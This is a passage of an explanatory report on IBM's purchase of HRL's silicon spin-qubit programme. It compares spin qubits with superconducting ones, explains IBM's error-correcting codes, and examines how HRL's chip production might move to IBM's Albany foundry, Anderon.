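| Temperature | 0.015 kelvin | 0.15 kelvin, measured in the electrons |
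| Control | Shaped microwave pulses | Voltage pulses |
| Connections | Metal lines, on a chip or between chips | Neighbouring qubits only |

The difference in speed becomes serious in long computations. Suppose Blue Jay's billion operations ran one after another and each took 12 rounds of checks. The program would finish in a little over three hours with 1-microsecond rounds, but would take about 12 days with 85-microsecond rounds. HRL spent most of each round moving and protecting qubits rather than checking them, so it has room to shorten its rounds. However, its CNOT alone takes almost as long as Google's whole round.

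The two kinds are closer on accuracy. HRL's average CNOT error of 0.3% is similar to that of many superconducting processors, though PostQuantum judges that HRL's results don't yet match the best of them. HRL's simulations suggest that the noise in its qubit chip would allow an error of 0.02%. If HRL could get close to that in a full processor, the greater accuracy of spin qubits might make up for some of their slowness, because more accurate qubits can use a smaller error-correcting code, which needs fewer checks.

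HRL's processor needs the same kind of refrigerator as IBM's, and HRL has published no test of it at 1 kelvin, so the two kinds of qubit differ less clearly in operating temperature than IBM's explainer implies. HRL's advantage in control is better established, although its current controller gives off too much heat to serve more than about 30 qubits.

### Why IBM's codes need long links

IBM uses quantum low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which need fewer physical qubits than the surface code because they hold many logical qubits in a single block. In both kinds of code, each check involves only a few qubits and each qubit takes part in only a few checks, which keeps errors from spreading.

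IBM's best-known code stores 12 logical qubits in 144 data qubits, uses another 144 qubits for the checks and has distance 12. Twelve surface codes of the same distance would need

12 × (2 × 12² − 1) = 3,444

physical qubits instead of 288, which is 12 times as many. Starling's ratio of 50 physical qubits per logical qubit is higher than this code's 24, because a computer also needs qubits for operations on the stored information.

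This saving is impossible if every check involves only nearby qubits. Let n be the number of data qubits in a code, k the number of logical qubits and d the distance. A theorem from 2010 shows that on a flat chip with short-range checks,

k × d² ≤ c × n

where c is a constant that depends on how far the checks reach. The surface code has k = 1 and n = d², so k × d² / n is 1, however large the grid. For IBM's code the same ratio is 12. With short-range checks, each logical qubit in effect needs its own patch of the chip, and a longer distance needs a larger patch. Long-range checks let the logical qubits share the same physical ones.

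In IBM's code, each qubit connects to six others, four nearby and two further away. Superconducting qubits can do this because a metal line can couple two circuits several millimetres apart. The lines have to cross without disturbing one another, so the chip needs extra layers. Business Day's *IBM unveils ‘Loon’ chip in quantum computing breakthrough* (2025) quotes Mark Horvath, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who called the approach "very, very clever" but said the extra connections make the chips harder to build. IBM makes the chips at a research complex in Albany, New York, that has the same tools as the most advanced chip factories.

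HRL's qubits can interact only with their neighbours. To connect two that are ten places apart, HRL would have to move one of them along the row with nine swaps, then move it back with nine more. At 15 pulses per swap, that takes 270 pulses. With the 2026 processor's error of 0.008% per pulse, the swaps would add an error of about 2.2%, more than double the surface code's threshold. If HRL reduced the error per pulse tenfold, they would add 0.2%, which might be acceptable, but the process would still be slow.

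Another option is to move electrons directly, as the Delft group does. This currently adds about as much error as HRL's ten-place move, but the error barely grows with distance. A chip with shuttling channels would also need more space. *A scalable dense silicon qubit architecture with logical operations* (2026) argues against spreading silicon qubits out, because shuttling takes time and the error-correcting code then needs a larger code distance to cope with the extra errors. It proposes dense arrays instead, but acknowledges that fitting enough wiring around the qubits would be difficult.

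The surface code is the simplest choice for HRL's present design. It needs no long links, but it requires about nine times as many physical qubits as IBM's codes. Spin qubits are small enough to make that acceptable if they can share wires and the controller uses far less power per qubit. HRL has not settled on a design, and *A digitally controlled silicon quantum processing unit* lists an architecture suited to the qubits' connections and noise as remaining work. IBM's experience with codes could help, but IBM cannot simply move the code it developed for Starling onto HRL's chip.

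### A successor, a hedge or a purchase of skills

IBM probably does not expect spin qubits to replace its superconducting ones. Gambetta named superconducting qubits as one of the possible winners, and IBM has not announced a spin-qubit computer or a date for one. HRL probably cost IBM less than $1 billion, while IBM is spending more than $10 billion on a programme built around superconducting machines. PostQuantum comes closest to the opposite view. It reads Gambetta's comments as an admission that superconducting qubits may not be the final technology, but it goes too far when it writes that IBM "just bet its future" on silicon spins.

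The evidence better supports seeing the acquisition as a hedge. NAND Research's *IBM Heron Quantum Processor* predicts no change to IBM's roadmap and describes HRL as protection in case superconducting qubits reach limits in wiring, refrigeration or error rates. The Next Web's *IBM just bought a quantum bet it doesn’t build* (2026) also calls the deal a hedge, "and more". IBM plans to spend $10 billion on one kind of qubit, so spending a fraction of that to develop another is reasonable even if the second has only a modest chance of proving better.

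Buying HRL protects IBM against some of these problems better than others. Errors in the two kinds of qubit have different physical causes, so a persistent flaw in superconducting materials may not affect spin qubits. Spin qubits would also help if chip area became the main constraint. But HRL's processor uses the same type of refrigerator as superconducting computers, needs about ten lines per qubit and puts a hot controller inside the refrigerator. If cooling or wiring limited the size of superconducting computers, computers built with today's spin qubits would reach the same limit at a much smaller size.

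Google also builds superconducting processors, but its second technology differs from them more than spin qubits do. Earlier in 2026 it expanded into neutral atoms, as Quartz noted. Laser beams hold individual atoms in a vacuum and can bring distant ones together for a gate. This suits LDPC codes and avoids the wiring around each qubit, although the operations are much slower than superconducting ones. Neutral atoms are a better hedge than spin qubits because they share fewer weaknesses with superconducting chips, but Google can reuse less of its chipmaking and refrigeration. Gambetta's insistence on a common foundation makes IBM's second path cheaper but more exposed to the problems of the first.

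IonQ, which builds computers from trapped ions (charged atoms held in place by electric fields), agreed to buy the American chip manufacturer SkyWater to control production. IBM already had chipmaking facilities, so its purchase was instead for a new type of qubit and the people who know how to build it.

IBM may also have wanted HRL's skills for its superconducting computers. The Next Web argues that HRL's control chips, cables and packaging will help IBM whichever kind of qubit succeeds, because both kinds use silicon. The shared material is not enough to show that, because the two kinds need different signals, and some parts of HRL's system would transfer much more easily than others.

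The superconducting ribbon cable is the best candidate. HRL measured very little leakage between the cable's wires at frequencies up to 10 gigahertz, and IBM's qubits work at around 5 gigahertz. The cable also conducts little heat, which would be just as useful to a superconducting processor. IBM would still have to check how much signal is lost at each end and whether the wires can carry the power its qubits need.

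The controller would need more changes. It produces voltage steps and cannot generate the shaped microwaves that rotate superconducting qubits. It is closer to what IBM needs for couplers, which many superconducting processors switch on and off with simple pulses of current. But HRL's controller drives electrodes that draw almost no current, so its output circuits would need to be redesigned. Other engineers have already built low-temperature chips for this job, including a 16-channel one by Tien and colleagues that HRL's paper cites. It was made with a 14-nanometre process, much newer than HRL's 130-nanometre one.

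These skills probably made HRL more attractive, but they do not explain the whole purchase. IBM could have hired engineers or licensed the cable without taking over the qubit programme, and Gambetta singled out the spin-qubit team when he explained the deal. HRL's skills could still benefit IBM before it decides whether to build a spin-qubit computer. IBM could test the ribbon in an existing refrigerator within a few years, while the size of HRL's qubits is unlikely to help before the mid-2030s.

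## Manufacturing spin qubits after the purchase

HRL makes small numbers of spin-qubit chips in California. IBM has a new company in Albany, New York, that makes quantum chips on a larger scale, and IBM's research director has said HRL's production will move to the state. HRL and ordinary chip factories use many of the same tools, but HRL's process includes several steps that a standard factory does not offer.

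### How HRL makes its chips

HRL grows crystal layers on 200-millimetre silicon wafers by chemical vapour deposition, in which gases react on a hot wafer and leave a solid film. The first layer is a thick buffer of silicon-germanium. Germanium atoms are larger than silicon's, so the atoms in the buffer sit slightly more than 1% further apart than in pure silicon. HRL polishes the buffer flat, then grows a thin silicon layer, which holds the electrons, between two silicon-germanium barriers. The silicon stretches to match the crystal beneath it, which lowers the energy of its electrons and keeps them from escaping into the barriers. The barriers are 25% to 35% germanium, according to *A digitally controlled silicon quantum processing unit*.

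HRL makes its qubits with more specialised gases than an ordinary factory uses. About 4.7% of natural silicon is silicon-29 and 7.8% of natural germanium is germanium-73, and both isotopes have magnetic nuclei that disturb the qubits. HRL therefore uses silicon enriched in silicon-28, which has no nuclear spin, and germanium with much less germanium-73.

HRL then implants phosphorus to make electrical contacts and argon to disable the areas that should not conduct. It draws the electrodes with an electron beam because their smallest features repeat every 70 nanometres. HRL makes three levels of fine wiring by etching holes and trenches into glass, lining them with titanium nitride, filling them with tungsten and polishing away the excess. Three coarser levels of niobium wiring spread the connections out to aluminium pads at a spacing that a package can match.

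HRL first probes the wafer's pads to find the chips with the most working connections. It then adds indium bumps, cuts the wafer apart and attaches the chosen chips to their packages.

### What the yield figures measure

HRL selects its chips at room temperature, where the qubits cannot work. The supplement to *A digitally controlled silicon quantum processing unit* charts, for one recent batch, how many of the 188 lines on each chip passed the probe test and how many of the chip's three-dot qubits had all their lines pass. HRL gives no average for either count. It says the batch did better than those that supplied the chips for its published experiments, but was typical of recent production.

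The probe test can find faulty wiring, but it cannot show whether a dot will hold a single electron, how noisy the dot is or how accurate its gates will be. The qubit counts are therefore closer to an upper limit on working qubits than a count of them. HRL can sometimes work around a bad dot by grouping the others differently. Its largest published test needed only seven of a possible 18 qubits, so a chip with several broken lines could still have been good enough.

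Larger chips will need much better yields. The table shows the effect of different success rates, assuming that lines fail independently and each qubit needs ten lines, about the same ratio as on HRL's chip. The rates are examples and do not come from HRL.

| Lines that work | HRL-sized chips with all 188 working | Qubits lost on a million-qubit chip |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 15% | About 100,000 |
| 99.9% | 83% | About 10,000 |
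| 99.99% | 98% | About 1,000 |

A million-qubit chip would almost never be perfect, even in the last row. Error-correcting codes can be adapted to avoid some dead qubits, but each gap weakens the code around it.

The qubits themselves also need testing, which takes much longer because the chip must be cooled. HRL's separate test system can control nine dots at a time, so testing all 54 dots takes at least six configurations. Testing the three million dots of a million-qubit chip would take more than 300,000. In the summary of his March 2026 talk, Ladd listed the need for fast testing at the operating temperature among the obstacles to larger arrays.

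### Anderon

IBM (2026) announced Anderon on 21 May, two months before it agreed to buy HRL. Anderon is a pure-play foundry, meaning it makes chips for other companies and does not sell its own computers. It uses 300-millimetre wafers and is headquartered in Albany. Senator Chuck Schumer's office, in *Schumer Applauds Major New IBM Investment*, placed the plant at Albany NanoTech, the research complex where IBM already makes its quantum chips. Quartz placed it in "New Albany", which appears to be a mistake.

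As of May, IBM and the US Department of Commerce had signed only a letter of intent. The department proposed to provide $1 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. IBM promised $1 billion in cash, along with patents, equipment and staff, and said it expected other investors to join later.

IBM (2026) announced on 16 September that Anderon and the department had completed the agreement for the federal award. IBM puts the award at $1 billion, while NIST, the Commerce Department agency responsible for the law's research funding, puts it at "up to $1 billion". The government may therefore pay less than the full $1 billion, and a signed award does not mean that Anderon has received the money.

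Reuters reported in May that the government would take an equity stake in return, but this is less clear. In its September announcement, IBM calls Anderon "an IBM company" and does not mention a government stake.

IBM also said in September that Anderon's first wafers were going through production. Anderon could not have built and equipped a new chip factory in the four months since May, so it must be using existing facilities in Albany. Running wafers is an early step. Nordqvist (2026) noted in *IBM-backed Anderon finalizes up to $1B US quantum foundry award* that Anderon had not disclosed its future customers, yields or a date for commercial production.

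Anderon is starting with superconducting qubits and their supporting electronics, and plans to add other kinds later. The government is also funding a possible competitor for that later work. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with GlobalFoundries* describes a final award of up to $375 million to GlobalFoundries, a large contract chipmaker, partly for a quantum foundry that will serve several kinds of qubit. Other spin-qubit companies might prefer GlobalFoundries, because using Anderon would mean giving their designs to a rival's subsidiary.

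### Whether HRL's production will move

IBM commits to very little in its written announcements. When it signed the deal in July, IBM mentioned "potential plans to develop spin qubit manufacturing" with Anderon. When the deal closed in August, it mentioned only "opportunities for future collaboration". The September announcement about Anderon mentions neither HRL nor spin qubits.

The only definite statement about a near-term move to IBM's New York facility comes from Gambetta's July interview with Reuters, which Quartz reported. GovCon Wire repeated it in August, citing the same interview.

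The interview and the announcements can both be accurate. IBM could first move HRL's process to its own research line in Albany, where the team could keep changing the design, and transfer it to Anderon only once there is a design to make in volume. Gambetta's "New York facility" could mean either site. IBM has not published a date, and Gambetta spoke about production without saying whether the staff would move.

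HRL also has to keep supplying chips during any move. Its contract with the Army to provide spin-qubit devices to other researchers runs until September 2027. The safest approach would be to keep the California line running until chips from Albany perform as well as those from California, although that means paying for two lines at once.

### What the move would involve

The most obvious change is wafer size. A 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of HRL's, so it holds at least 2.25 times as many chips of the same size. But most machines handle only one wafer size, and IBM would have to redevelop each step on its own equipment. The crystal layers may be the hardest part. Stress in a film bends the wafer beneath it, and the larger wafer is only slightly thicker, so the same film would bend it about twice as far. A bent wafer is harder to hold flat and to pattern accurately. Intel has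 made silicon-germanium qubits on 300-millimetre wafers, so the problem can be solved, but its layers differ from HRL's.

IBM would also have to preserve the large energy gap between the electrons' two valley states, which HRL achieves across entire wafers. The gap depends on the arrangement of atoms in and around the silicon layer, so too much heat in a later step could change it by blurring the boundaries between layers. IBM could check for this without building complete qubits, because HRL has estimated the gap from simpler test structures. HRL measured how the structures' electrical resistance changed in a magnetic field at temperatures above 1.6 kelvin, and found a gap of about two thousandths of an electronvolt.

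The electrodes would need a different patterning method. An electron beam draws a pattern piece by piece, which suits a laboratory because the designers can change the pattern without making a new mask. A factory projects the whole pattern of a chip through a mask in one exposure, and the wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be:

smallest repeat distance ≈ wavelength / (2 × numerical aperture)

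The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The best ordinary deep-ultraviolet machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so their limit is about 71.5 nanometres, just above HRL's 70. IBM would have to split each pattern between two exposures, make the dots slightly larger or use extreme-ultraviolet light. An extreme-ultraviolet machine with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33 has a limit of about 20 nanometres, so it could print HRL's pattern easily. The Albany complex has such machines, but they are expensive to run, and HRL's three fine levels each need one pattern for the holes and another for the trenches.

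Anderon's experience with superconducting chips would help more with the upper half of HRL's chip than with the lower half. Anderon plans to offer superconducting wiring and metal bumps, both of which HRL uses. But it would have to add steps to make the silicon-germanium layers, implanted contacts and quantum dots, which superconducting qubits don't have. HRL's chip has no Josephson junctions, which are the most delicate part of a superconducting qubit.

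Sharing a factory also raises the risk of contamination. Some metals spread quickly through hot silicon and ruin the devices in it, so factories restrict which wafers may enter each machine. HRL adds niobium and indium near the end, after the sensitive layers are buried, but IBM would still have to keep traces of those metals away from machines that handle new wafers. Germanium may need its own rules because some standard cleaning liquids dissolve it.

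The isotopes create a stricter version of the same problem. In the silicon layer of HRL's 2022 device, 800 atoms per million were magnetic. If leftover ordinary silicon from a shared machine made up 1.7% of a new layer, it would add another 800 per million. IBM would probably need a machine reserved for purified gases, or very thorough cleaning between uses.

Purified layers with a total thickness of 300 nanometres would weigh about 0.07 grams on a 300-millimetre wafer. Consumption would be considerably higher, because most of the gas passes through the machine without becoming part of the film. Few companies produce these isotopes, and IBM would need material of consistent purity from one delivery to the next.

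### Can ordinary chip factories make spin qubits?

IBM writes in its explainer that manufacturers can make spin qubits with "existing semiconductor fabrication tools". This is largely true, but it does not mean that HRL could send its design to an ordinary factory and order the chips.

| Part of the process | Common in chip factories | What HRL does differently |
|---|---|---|
| Crystal layers | Chemical vapour deposition; some silicon-germanium | Thick buffer, purified isotopes and a special layer design |
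| Contacts | Implanted phosphorus | Little |
| Fine electrodes | Etched trenches, tungsten and polishing | Electron-beam patterning |
| Upper wiring | Copper or aluminium | Niobium |
| Attachment to the package | Solder bumps | Indium bumps |
| Testing | Probes at room temperature | Further tests near absolute zero |

A commercial foundry made the controller for HRL's processor with a standard process that other customers can order, but HRL had to make the qubit chip itself. HRL describes the lower part of that chip as proprietary and the wiring above it as industry-standard. The wiring's methods fit that description better than its materials, since few factories use niobium.

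The best evidence for IBM's claim comes from Intel and imec, which have made working spin qubits on 300-millimetre lines with industrial equipment, although they also adapted their processes for qubits. None of HRL's additions seems impossible on such a line, but each makes the process less standard, which reduces the savings from sharing a factory with ordinary chips. Those savings depend on volume, and a factory that makes a few thousand quantum wafers a year would have far fewer chances to find and remove defects than one that makes a million ordinary wafers.

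### Wiring, cables and uniformity

HRL needs denser wiring within the qubit chip because the wires must leave the array through its edges, and an array's perimeter grows more slowly than its area. If neighbouring dots are 140 nanometres apart, an array of three rows of 18 has a perimeter of about 5.9 micrometres. At one wire every 70 nanometres, three levels of wiring have room for about 250 wires, enough for the chip's 188 lines.

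A million qubits in a square array would have an edge of about 970 micrometres, which leaves room for about 14,000 wires on each level. At ten lines per qubit, the chip would need more than 700 levels of wiring, while the most advanced ordinary chips have fewer than 25. Spacing the dots twice as far apart would only halve the number of levels.

HRL therefore has to let electrodes share wires, put switches among the dots or bring connections in from above or below. Anderon plans to offer vertical connections through the wafer, but these are usually several micrometres wide, dozens of times the distance between dots. There is no room for one per electrode, though they could supply groups of electrodes through switches.

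The cable between the qubits and the controller also has to become easier to manufacture. HRL already makes the ribbon with wafer processes, then joins each end to a ten-layer circuit board with indium bumps. Each ribbon covers about 6 square centimetres. At today's ratio of ribbons to qubits, a million-qubit machine would need 28,000 ribbons, which would fill roughly 240 wafers 300 millimetres across. Anderon already lists components for carrying signals to and from qubits among its products, so it might be able to make HRL's cables before it can make HRL's qubits.

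Large chips will also have to be more uniform. If HRL tuned one dot at a time and took a minute to find the right voltages for each, a million-qubit chip with three dots per qubit would take nearly six years. HRL would have to tune many dots at once, and the chips would have to be uniform enough for the same starting voltages to work for almost every dot.

Some evidence suggests that HRL's dots are already fairly uniform. In the distance-5 test, most pairs of dots needed similar pulse lengths to produce the same rotation, and HRL traced the two exceptions to a fault in the circuit board. But the test used only part of one selected chip. Measurements on many chips from several wafers would better show whether a factory could consistently produce uniform dots.
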